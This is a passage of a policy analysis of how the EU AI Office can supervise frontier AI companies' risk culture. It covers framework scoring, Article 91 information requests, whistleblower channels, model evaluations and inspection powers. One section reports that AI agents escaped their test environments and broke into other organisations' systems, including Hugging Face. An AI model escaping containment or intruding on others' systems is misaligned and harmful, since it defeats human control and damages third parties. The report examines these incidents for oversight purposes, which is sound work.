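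In a comparison of companies' risk governance with the Code, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the following documents from four signatories:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, of May 2025;
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, of April 2025;
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, of September 2025;
- xAI's Risk Management Framework, of August 2025.

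Anthropic and OpenAI published their versions before the Code was final, so they could not have written them to match its exact wording. Google DeepMind and xAI published theirs afterwards.

The most detailed scoring of such documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

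Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best performer on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

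Risk governance includes risk culture, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. It has by far the widest gap between the typical company and the peer ceiling. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed. This is encouraging for the AI Office because, if at least one company has already publicly committed to most of these practices, the others will find it hard to call them impractical.

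In governance, the companies scored lowest on roles that are supposed to be independent of the product teams. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal audit. Both roles are in the checklist for Measure 8.1. A signatory with neither could not rely on that checklist unless it had an equivalent to internal audit and qualified for the lighter rules on smaller companies.

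The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could make or veto the final decision. Such wording makes it hard to identify departures from a commitment in a yearly assessment. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision was sensible or simply lowered the standard. The Code's changelogs should make it easier for the AI Office to tell.

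The scores are most useful to the AI Office for deciding which companies to question first and about what. A low score does not prove that a company has a poor risk culture. The researchers caution that written commitments may not reflect actual practice, that they scored only the presence of a commitment, not its quality, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could, for example, treat dissenting staff well without having written about it. The benchmark is also stricter than the Code in places, and not all 12 companies are signatories.

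### What a signatory loses if it does not adhere

The AI Office can treat a signatory differently without opening a formal case. The European Commission ties the Code's predictability and lighter paperwork to adherence, so signing alone does not secure them. In its general questions and answers, the Commission adds that companies that adhere enjoy "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take.

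A signatory that loses these benefits faces broader questioning because it must show by other means that it meets each duty in Article 55. This takes time and leaves more room for disagreement than checking the company against a known list of measures.

The extent of the loss is uncertain. The Commission's questions and answers cover only the case where a company opts out of a whole chapter and loses the Code's benefits "in that respect". By analogy, a signatory that neglects only the culture measure might lose the benefits only for that measure. This would have little effect, since Article 55 contains no separate duty about culture that the company would have to prove it meets in another way. The consequences would be much more serious if the AI Office concluded that the company's descriptions of its own practices were unreliable, because the AI Office relies on such descriptions for every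 other measure too.

A signatory could almost immediately lose the extra time the Code allows for delivering a full Model Report. Under Measure 7.7, the report may be up to 15 business days late if the signatory sends a shorter interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be "acting in good faith". A company that had misled the AI Office about how it treats internal warnings could hardly count on this extension. It would have to finish the full report before each launch, and three weeks matter in a market where competitors release new models every few months.

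Neither the Code nor Article 56 contains a procedure for removing a company from the list of signatories, or criteria for deciding that it has stopped adhering to the Code. The AI Office can withdraw its trust gradually and in private, which makes it easy to act on doubts about a company's risk culture. But this informal pressure does not show other companies what the AI Office considers unacceptable, and it leaves the company concerned with no formal decision to challenge.

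### Staff and expertise

All of this work requires staff with time to read the documents and ask follow-up questions. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect. If the rules cover 5 to 15 providers, as the Code's drafters expected, the unit has about two to seven people per provider, and they also have to evaluate models.

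Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined staff figure of 71 for the two units most involved, which cover regulation and compliance and the risks of the most advanced models. The compliance unit may handle questions about reporting lines, bonuses and the treatment of objections as much as the safety experts do, so the combined figure is probably the better measure of capacity to check Commitment 8.

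Critics had called for far more staff. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who had drafted its safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole AI Act. They also wanted faster recruitment and higher pay, citing the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which had hired experts from leading AI companies despite having no regulation to enforce. Earlier, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had reported that the AI Office had attracted some strong technical staff but still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

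After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, answered that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. She said the EU's cybersecurity agency was also providing support.

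The Commission also expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027, bringing them to roughly 110 people. Politis describes the posts already advertised as contract positions, whereas recital 29 of the Digital Omnibus calls for a sufficient number of permanent staff with in-depth expertise. Permanent staff matter for supervising risk culture because someone who has followed a company for several years is more likely to notice changes, such as a risk officer who no longer speaks in meetings.

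Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This is sensible for a unit that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Judging a company's culture also takes people who can interview employees, interpret pay schemes and recognise a staff survey designed to produce good results.

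## Requests for information

When documents and dialogues leave a question open, the Commission can formally request the information under Article 91 of the AI Act, and the provider must answer. This power matters for the culture measure because signatories have not promised to send survey results, bonus criteria or board minutes.

### What the Commission may ask for

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act.

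A signatory's Framework and Model Reports arguably count as Article 55 documentation, since the company writes them to show that it meets that article. Staff surveys and bonus schemes almost certainly do not, so the Commission would have to explain why it needs them. As with monitoring, the safest justification is the company's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company could challenge a request that concerned only whether it follows Measure 8.3, because the Commission must need the information to assess compliance with the Act.

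There is no case law on this necessity test yet, but the Commission's power to request information in competition cases is subject to a similar test. The EU courts have mostly let the Commission decide what it needs, provided it can reasonably suppose that the information will help establish whether the suspected infringement took place. They also expect the Commission to explain its requests clearly. In 2016, the Court of Justice annulled requests to several cement producers because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely.

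Article 91 is wider in one respect, because the Commission can request information as part of routine supervision, without suspecting an infringement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, also allows it to do so before opening formal proceedings.

Every request has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no standard deadline, and the Commission may extend a deadline if the company gives good reasons before it expires. Each request also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can fine the company for the conduct under investigation, up to ten years in total. The extra time is useful for investigating risk culture, since evidence of how a company treated an internal warning may emerge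 only after the people involved have left.

A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write. Lawyers will probably draft most answers about culture, and they are likely to describe the company's policies accurately but say little about how its staff work day to day. The AI Office therefore has good reason to ask for existing documents rather than descriptions.

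### Dialogue before a request and confidentiality after it

Before sending a request, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. This is more formal than a technical compliance dialogue because the invitation alone restarts the five-year period for fines. A structured dialogue would be useful before a request about culture because AI Office staff do not know which records a company keeps or what it calls them. If they learn that the company runs a "speak-up survey" every March, they can ask for it by name. But this also gives the company advance warning, and Article 91 does not require the company to preserve chat messages once the dialogue begins.

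The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request when it needs information for its own tasks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least one third of the members (20 of the 60 experts) must authorise this.

Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets, but the confidentiality rules in Article 78 protect them once the company has handed them over. After formal proceedings open, the Commission may also ask the company to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does not do so, for example because it marks all of its board minutes confidential without giving reasons, the Commission may treat the documents as not confidential.

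### What "simple request" means

The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The term does not appear in Article 91 but is familiar from EU competition law, where the Commission can ask for information either by simple request or by decision.

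In a competition case, a company does not have to answer a simple request for information, but the Commission can fine it for giving incorrect or misleading information. If the Commission requests the information by decision, the company must reply, and the Commission can impose penalties for each day of delay. The company can challenge the decision in court.

| Instrument | Fine for not answering | Fine for a misleading answer | Daily penalties |
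|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request in competition law | No | Yes | No |
| Decision in competition law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request to a model provider under Article 91 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision under Article 75a(3), for certain AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 91 request, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, so a "simple" request is more demanding than its name suggests. Before August, Virkkunen announced that requests would "become mandatory", Pisonero Hernández reported. Lawfare gave a lower fine ceiling for unanswered requests than for other infringements, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for both.

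Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* suggests that, in practice, the Commission may follow an unanswered request with a new one, and only then with a possible fine. This sequence resembles the two steps in competition law and may explain the title, although Article 101 does not require a second request.

The Commission cannot impose daily penalties on a model provider that is slow to answer a request for information. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention "periodic penalty payments", but neither gives the Commission the power to impose them. Its only financial sanction is a fine, and before imposing one it must send preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond. A provider that does not want to hand over its board minutes before a major launch can therefore delay for a while.

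The Digital Omnibus created daily penalties for some AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* shows, the Commission can issue a decision ordering a company to answer and charge it up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that these powers cover systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT seems to qualify. But the duty to manage systemic risk applies to providers of models, so the Commission would struggle to use a power over systems to demand evidence about risk culture.

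### The first requests in August 2026

The Commission most likely sent its first requests on 24 August, though sources differ. Mätzler gives that date, and it fits the Euractiv interview of 26 August, in which Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later dates in other sources probably reflect how the news spread. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, gives 29 August, though partly as the day on which Virkkunen confirmed the requests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported requests to dozens of companies on 1 September.

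The requests had two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety strand went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- how they take safety recommendations from outside into account;
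- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission sent the requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some later reports use the figure of 30 for all the requests. The recipients of the different requests may also have overlapped, since Mätzler describes the Article 55 questions as an addition for providers of models with systemic risk.

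None of the reported questions dealt with culture, internal responsibility or resources. The question about outside recommendations came closest, because it concerned how a company responds to criticism.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. Huxiu names both, along with Google, but its list looks doubtful. Virkkunen would not identify any company, and she told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. It adds that the Commission was in contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic but did not say whether either had received a formal request.

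Whether a company received a request seems to have depended more on its contact with the AI Office than on whether it had signed the Code. Lawfare had pointed out in May that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code could expect more requests. Lawfare suggested starting with a request to every signatory to establish a baseline. The Commission instead began mostly with the companies it knew least about. It has not published a list of recipients, but only 22 companies had signed all or part of the Code by September, so at least nine of the more than 30 recipients had not signed. Regular dialogue with the AI Office may therefore delay formal requests to a signatory, including requests about risk culture.

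### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the requests. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

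On the same day, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on how well developers can monitor their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The experts reportedly warned that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. If companies leave incidents unreported, the AI Office cannot rely on incident reports to decide when to ask about culture.

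By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the requests covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

The question about changed practices comes closer to the culture measure than anything else in the publicly known requests. But a company could answer it with a list of technical fixes, such as stricter isolation of its test networks. To learn about culture, the AI Office would have to ask who noticed the first signs of trouble, whom they told and what their managers did. Huxiu reports that, according to security experts, OpenAI's team observed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue. If so, messages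 and meeting notes from those weeks could show whether managers made a reasonable judgement on the evidence they had or dismissed a warning.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

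### Whether the Act covers testing before release

OpenAI and Anthropic could invoke Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release, because the incidents happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to these activities. He also thought it a stretch to argue that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Huxiu adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research and development before release.

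An unnamed Commission official, however, told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison shows why a regulator would want this power, but not which provision of the Act grants it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and neither company supplied the escaped agents to anyone. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act's scope, but the Act defines this as planned testing of an AI system, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

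The Commission has a better argument if it starts from the models that the two companies have already released. Under Article 55, the companies have duties for these models, including a duty to assess risks that stem from development. If an escaped model or a closely related one later reached the EU market, its provider had to take account of what it had learned from the escape. The Commission could therefore ask about an escape even if the escape itself was not an infringement. Stanciuc mentions a related theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

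The dispute matters less for questions about culture, because the managers who handle warnings during testing usually decide on released models too. A request about how they treat objections in general does not depend on whether the Act covers a particular test, so a provider would find it much harder to resist than a request limited to a single unreleased model.

### A specimen request about culture

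Suppose the Commission wants to know whether a signatory keeps its commitment on risk culture. The company has a model with systemic risk on the EU market, and its Framework mentions a yearly staff survey. The request would cite Article 91(1) as its legal basis. Its stated purpose would be to assess whether the company meets its duty under Article 55(1) to assess and mitigate systemic risks, given that the company relies on the Code to show compliance. The request would cover the period since August 2025.

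The table lists ten items the Commission might request. "Risk duty" means the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the measures are those in the Code.

| Item requested | Duty it relates to | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff survey questions, response rates and results by team | Risk duty; Measure 8.3 on surveys | The Code does not require a survey, and results from small teams could identify people |
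| 2. Log of internal reports about systemic risk, with dates, decisions and outcomes | Risk duty; Measure 8.3 on reporting channels | The log would expose staff who reported in confidence |
| 3. Bonus and promotion criteria for the heads of research, product and risk | Risk duty; Measure 8.3 on incentives | Pay is a trade secret and has no bearing on a model's safety |
| 4. Board and committee minutes on systemic risk, with the papers members received | Risk duty; Measures 8.1 and 8.2 on oversight | The minutes contain legal advice and business strategy |
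| 5. File on the latest release decision, including written objections and replies | Risk duty; Measure 10.1 on records of key decisions | The discussions took place before release, outside the Act's scope |
| 6. Planned and actual staff, budget and computing power for safety work, by quarter | Duty to evaluate models, and risk duty; Measure 8.2 | The figures are commercially sensitive, and the Act sets no minimum |
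| 7. Latest yearly assessment of the Framework, with recorded departures from it | Risk duty; Measure 1.3 | The company would have to incriminate itself |
| 8. Whistleblower policy and dated notices to staff | Risk duty; Measure 8.3 on informing workers | Few, as the policy may already be public |
| 9. Standard severance and confidentiality agreements, and the number of people dismissed after the company learned that they had contacted an authority about systemic risk | Risk duty; Measure 8.3 on retaliation | Employment disputes are private, and each dismissal had other reasons |
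| 10. Timeline of one serious incident: who noticed it, whom they told, when executives learned of it and what changed | Duty to track and report serious incidents | The incident happened during testing, or is the subject of a lawsuit |

Items 5 and 10 would probably reveal the most, because they show how people behaved when safety conflicted with a deadline.

The Commission can meet several of the objections by wording its requests carefully. For items 1 and 2, it can accept results for groups large enough to protect anonymity, and reports with names removed. For item 3, it can ask what people earn bonuses for without asking how much they earn. If the head of product gets a bonus for launching on time but nothing for finding a serious flaw, that is relevant to whether the company's risk assessments are unbiased.

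A company can correctly object that the Code does not require a survey, but this does not justify refusing to answer. If it has no survey, it can say so, and that would be a complete answer. In this example, that answer would also reveal a discrepancy with the company's own Framework, which mentions a yearly survey.

### Legal privilege and self-incrimination

Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation contains a rule on legal privilege, the protection for confidential communications with lawyers. Companies will probably invoke the principles that the EU courts developed in competition cases. The courts based those principles on the rights of defence, so the same principles should also apply to AI Act proceedings that can end in a fine.

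In competition cases, privilege covers a company's communication with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, if the communication serves the company's defence. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2010, in a case brought by the chemical company Akzo Nobel, that privilege does not cover in-house lawyers. It also does not cover lawyers qualified only in the United States. This could surprise the leading developers, most of which are American. If an in-house lawyer in San Francisco writes a memo advising a manager on how to deal with a dissenting engineer, US law may protect the memo, but the Commission can still demand it. Where privilege applies, it protects only the advice, so the company could redact a passage of its board minutes but would have to hand over the rest.

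Companies also have only limited protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to provide factual answers and existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but may not require it to admit one. The Commission could therefore ask how many employees objected to a release and what happened to each objection, but not why the company had failed to maintain a healthy risk culture.

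On this reasoning, the company would have to hand over its yearly assessment (item 7), because the document already exists. That could make companies less candid in later assessments. The AI Office would be wise to treat a departure that a company records honestly more leniently than one the Office discovers itself.

### Why a misleading answer is easier to punish than a poor culture

Suppose the company replies to item 1 that 78% of its staff feel comfortable raising concerns, but leaves out that only a third of staff responded to the survey and that the figure for the safety team was 35%. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the answer was misleading and that the company had acted at least negligently. It could show much of this by comparing the answer with the full survey results.

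The Commission would have to do far more to fine the company for the poor culture itself. It would have to decide what a healthy risk culture requires, show that the company fell short, and then connect this failure to a breach of Article 55.

Competition law offers a precedent for fining a company solely for a misleading answer. In 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the review of its takeover of WhatsApp. Facebook had said that it could not reliably match user accounts across the two services, although its staff knew that this was technically possible. The Commission did not have to show that the takeover had harmed competition, and its approval of the deal stood.

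If the AI Office asks whether a company encourages open discussion, the company can say yes, and nobody can prove the answer false. Questions about dates, numbers and named documents are harder to evade. Article 101 appears to penalise misleading information only when a company gives it in reply to an Article 91 request. A misleading remark in a technical compliance dialogue would probably go unpunished, so the AI Office has reason to repeat its most important questions in a formal request.

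A company with a poor culture can avoid this kind of fine by answering truthfully. If it admits that it has no survey and that managers ignored all four internal reports, the Commission gains evidence but still has to make the harder case that the company breached Article 55.

The Commission also has to detect false answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, warned that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, such as those about computing use and evaluation results. Claims about culture are harder to check, because the Commission needs either another internal document or a witness's account.

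## Whistleblowers, model evaluations and the powers the AI Office lacks

Employees are usually the best witnesses to a company's risk culture. In May 2024, after the news site Vox reported the practice, OpenAI released former employees from exit agreements under which they could lose their equity if they criticised the company. Without a tip, a regulator would have had little reason to ask for those agreements.

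### Reports from inside a company

Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower law, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to people who report infringements of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection began on 2 August 2026. Until then, whistleblowers relied mainly on confidentiality, unless their report also concerned an area that EU law already covered, such as product safety, privacy or information security. An engineer who reported weak cybersecurity in the spring of 2026 may have had legal protection, while a colleague who reported a careless risk assessment probably had none.

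The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, board members, trainees, former staff and job applicants. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. They may report to an authority without first raising the matter internally.

The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The AI Office aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The page doesn't give the number of reports received, so outsiders cannot tell whether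 staff at the leading companies use the tool.

The inbox is especially useful for reports about culture, because a whistleblower may at first report only that nobody dares to object. The AI Office can ask which release the person means, who attended the meeting and what the minutes are called, then formally request those minutes by name. But if only four people were in the meeting, such a precise request could expose the source. Asking for all minutes from a six-month period would be safer.

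The tool accepts a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists "harmful practices" as well as suspected infringements among the matters people can report. The Directive requires a suspected breach of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. An employee who reports that managers mock safety concerns may therefore not be protected, while one who reports that managers deleted a bad test result from a risk assessment has good grounds to suspect a breach of Article 55. Anyone reporting a poor risk culture would be wise to explain how it affected the company's assessment or mitigation of systemic risk.

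### Staff employed outside the EU

Most of the leading providers are American, and so are most of the people who could report on them. These people can use the tool, but it is doubtful that the Directive protects them. The Directive does not exclude people who work outside the EU, but it takes effect through the national laws of the member states. If a company dismisses a researcher in San Francisco for writing to the AI Office, the researcher will normally have to sue in the United States under American law. Someone with a contract at the same company's Dublin office is in a much stronger position.

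California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or specific people within the company. It does not cover reports to foreign regulators, so an employee in California who reports to the AI Office still relies mainly on anonymity for protection.

### The ban on retaliation and the Code's promise

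Unlike the Code, the Directive bans retaliation outright. The two also differ in whom and what they cover.

| | Directive 2019/1937 | Indicator in Measure 8.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the report is about | A breach of EU law | Systemic risks from the company's models, even if nobody broke the law |
| Who may receive it | The company, an authority or, under certain conditions, the public | On the most natural reading, competent authorities |
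| Where the person works | Depends on national law | No limit |
| Who has to prove the reason for a dismissal | The employer, once the person shows that they made a report and suffered harm | No rule |
| What follows from retaliation | Remedies and penalties under national law | Evidence against the company's risk culture |

The Code is broader for the researcher in San Francisco, because the company's promise has no geographical limit and does not depend on a breach of EU law. But the researcher could hardly sue to enforce that promise. They could only report the dismissal to the AI Office, which could use it as evidence that the company does not keep its promises on risk culture.

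One of the Code's recitals states that the culture measure does not affect the Directive, so a company's duties are not limited to the Code's wording. For example, a whistleblower policy that protects only people who contact an authority would match the Code's indicator. But a company with that policy could still violate the French law implementing the Directive if it punished someone in France for reporting a breach internally.

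The recital also separates the two kinds of enforcement. National courts and authorities decide whether a company unlawfully retaliated against someone, and the AI Office cannot award that person compensation or order the company to rehire them. But a court judgment against a signatory would give the AI Office better evidence of the company's culture than most internal documents, because a judge would already have heard both sides.

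### Alerts from the Scientific Panel and complaints from other companies

The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission may then use its powers over the provider, but it does not have to.

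An alert has to concern a model, so the panel could not issue one simply because a company ignores its safety staff. It could, however, describe the ignored warnings as part of the reason a particular model is dangerous. The panel's members may hear about such warnings from colleagues in the field, but they would have to go through the Commission to get proof.

Downstream providers have a separate channel under Article 89(2). CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists the matters they can raise, which include incident reporting, cybersecurity and, for models with systemic risk, risk assessment and mitigation. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them.

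A downstream provider can at least see how the developer responds to warnings from outside. For example, a software company might report three times that a model helps users attack computer networks, and receive a standard email each time. The company could not tell from those replies whether the developer's own engineers had raised the same problem.

Members of the public have no equivalent channel for models. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* page limits complaints under Article 85 to AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. These complaints are also not anonymous, so the tool is less suitable for employees with concerns than for dissatisfied customers.

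### Evaluating a model under Article 92

The AI Office can also examine the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, it may do so, after consulting the AI Board, in two situations:

- to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, if the answers to its requests for information are insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

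The European Commission may ask for access to a model through an API (an interface through which software sends requests to the model) or other technical means, and may ask for the source code. The Commission's implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the details (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). Access may extend to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may also inspect and change the running system's state, and may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have.

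The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could see which weaknesses the Commission was looking for and fix those before the results came out.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out model evaluations. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. Before appointing an expert, it considers ties such as shared ownership or staff, and contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object if it believes an expert is not qualified or independent, but it cannot veto the appointment.

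These are strong powers for studying a model, but they reveal little about the organisation behind it. A company that punishes everyone who raises concerns can still build a safe model, perhaps because the model is not very capable or the concerns turned out to be wrong. Even an excellent culture may not prevent a company from missing a danger that nobody knew how to test for. Employee-level access also covers only the model, not the company's email or the minutes of its release meetings.

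An evaluation could help most when its results contradict the company's account. Suppose a company states in its Model Report that a model cannot plan a cyberattack without expert help, but the Commission's evaluators get it to do so in an afternoon using the same tools as the company's testers. The AI Office would then have a reason to request the internal test results. If these showed that the testers had found the same thing and an executive had removed it from the report, the Commission would have evidence of both a flawed risk assessment and a poor risk culture.

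Contradictions can also come from differences in method, however. Martino Lena points out that when OpenAI tested the dangerous capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task but was unwilling to. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would report lower capabilities from the same transcripts. The AI Office would need to compare the methods before judging anyone's honesty.

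Paragraph 7 may be the most useful part of Article 92 for questions about culture. Before requesting access, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue about the company's internal testing, its safeguards and its "other internal procedures and measures" for mitigating systemic risk. How a company treats objections before a release fits this description well. But the paragraph only allows the AI Office to start the dialogue, and sets no separate penalty for vague answers.

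A company's choice of outside evaluators can also be evidence of its risk culture. Providers hire these evaluators for their own risk assessments, unlike the experts whom the Commission appoints. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score such evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, says that evaluators should be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. If a company repeatedly chose evaluators with low independence scores when better ones were available, the AI Office could reasonably ask whether the company wanted to avoid unfavourable findings.

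### Inspections and interviews

Regulators in other fields can visit a company and talk to its staff. The Commission can do this in competition cases and under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table compares these powers with those in the AI Act. "Certain AI systems" are those that only the AI Office supervises.

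| Power | AI Act: models | AI Act: certain AI systems | DSA: very large platforms and search engines | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect business premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Ask staff for explanations during an inspection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formally interview people who consent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Order a company to keep documents | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned, but officials can seal records during an inspection |
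| Appoint outside experts | Yes, to evaluate a model | Yes, to help monitor compliance | Yes, to help monitor compliance | Yes, to accompany officials on an inspection |

The most important power the AI Office lacks is the power to inspect. Competition officials can arrive unannounced, copy messages before anyone deletes them and ask an employee on the spot what a document means. Under the DSA, inspectors can also ask a platform to explain its organisation and business practices, which is close to what the AI Office would need to know about culture. The AI Office has to ask model providers for documents in writing and give them time to find them.

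The DSA and competition law provide only for interviews with people who agree to talk, and nothing in the AI Act prevents the AI Office from speaking to a willing employee. The difference is that the AI Office has no formal procedure for recording the employee's statement, which would make it easier to use as evidence later.

None of these laws gives the Commission a general right to station a monitor inside a company. In 2004, the Commission ordered Microsoft to accept and pay for a monitoring trustee with access to its staff, documents and source code. The EU's General Court annulled that part of the decision in 2007 because the Commission had no power to delegate its investigation in this way or to charge Microsoft for it. In competition law, such monitors therefore usually work at companies that have agreed to them, for example to get a merger approved.

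### Whether the powers over AI systems could reach a provider's governance

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office many of these powers over certain AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates them to 2 August 2026. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the inspection powers in an earlier draft as comparable to those in competition law. Under the adopted text from the Council of the EU, officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, and question staff and record their answers. If the company obstructs them, they can ask national authorities for help, including from the police.

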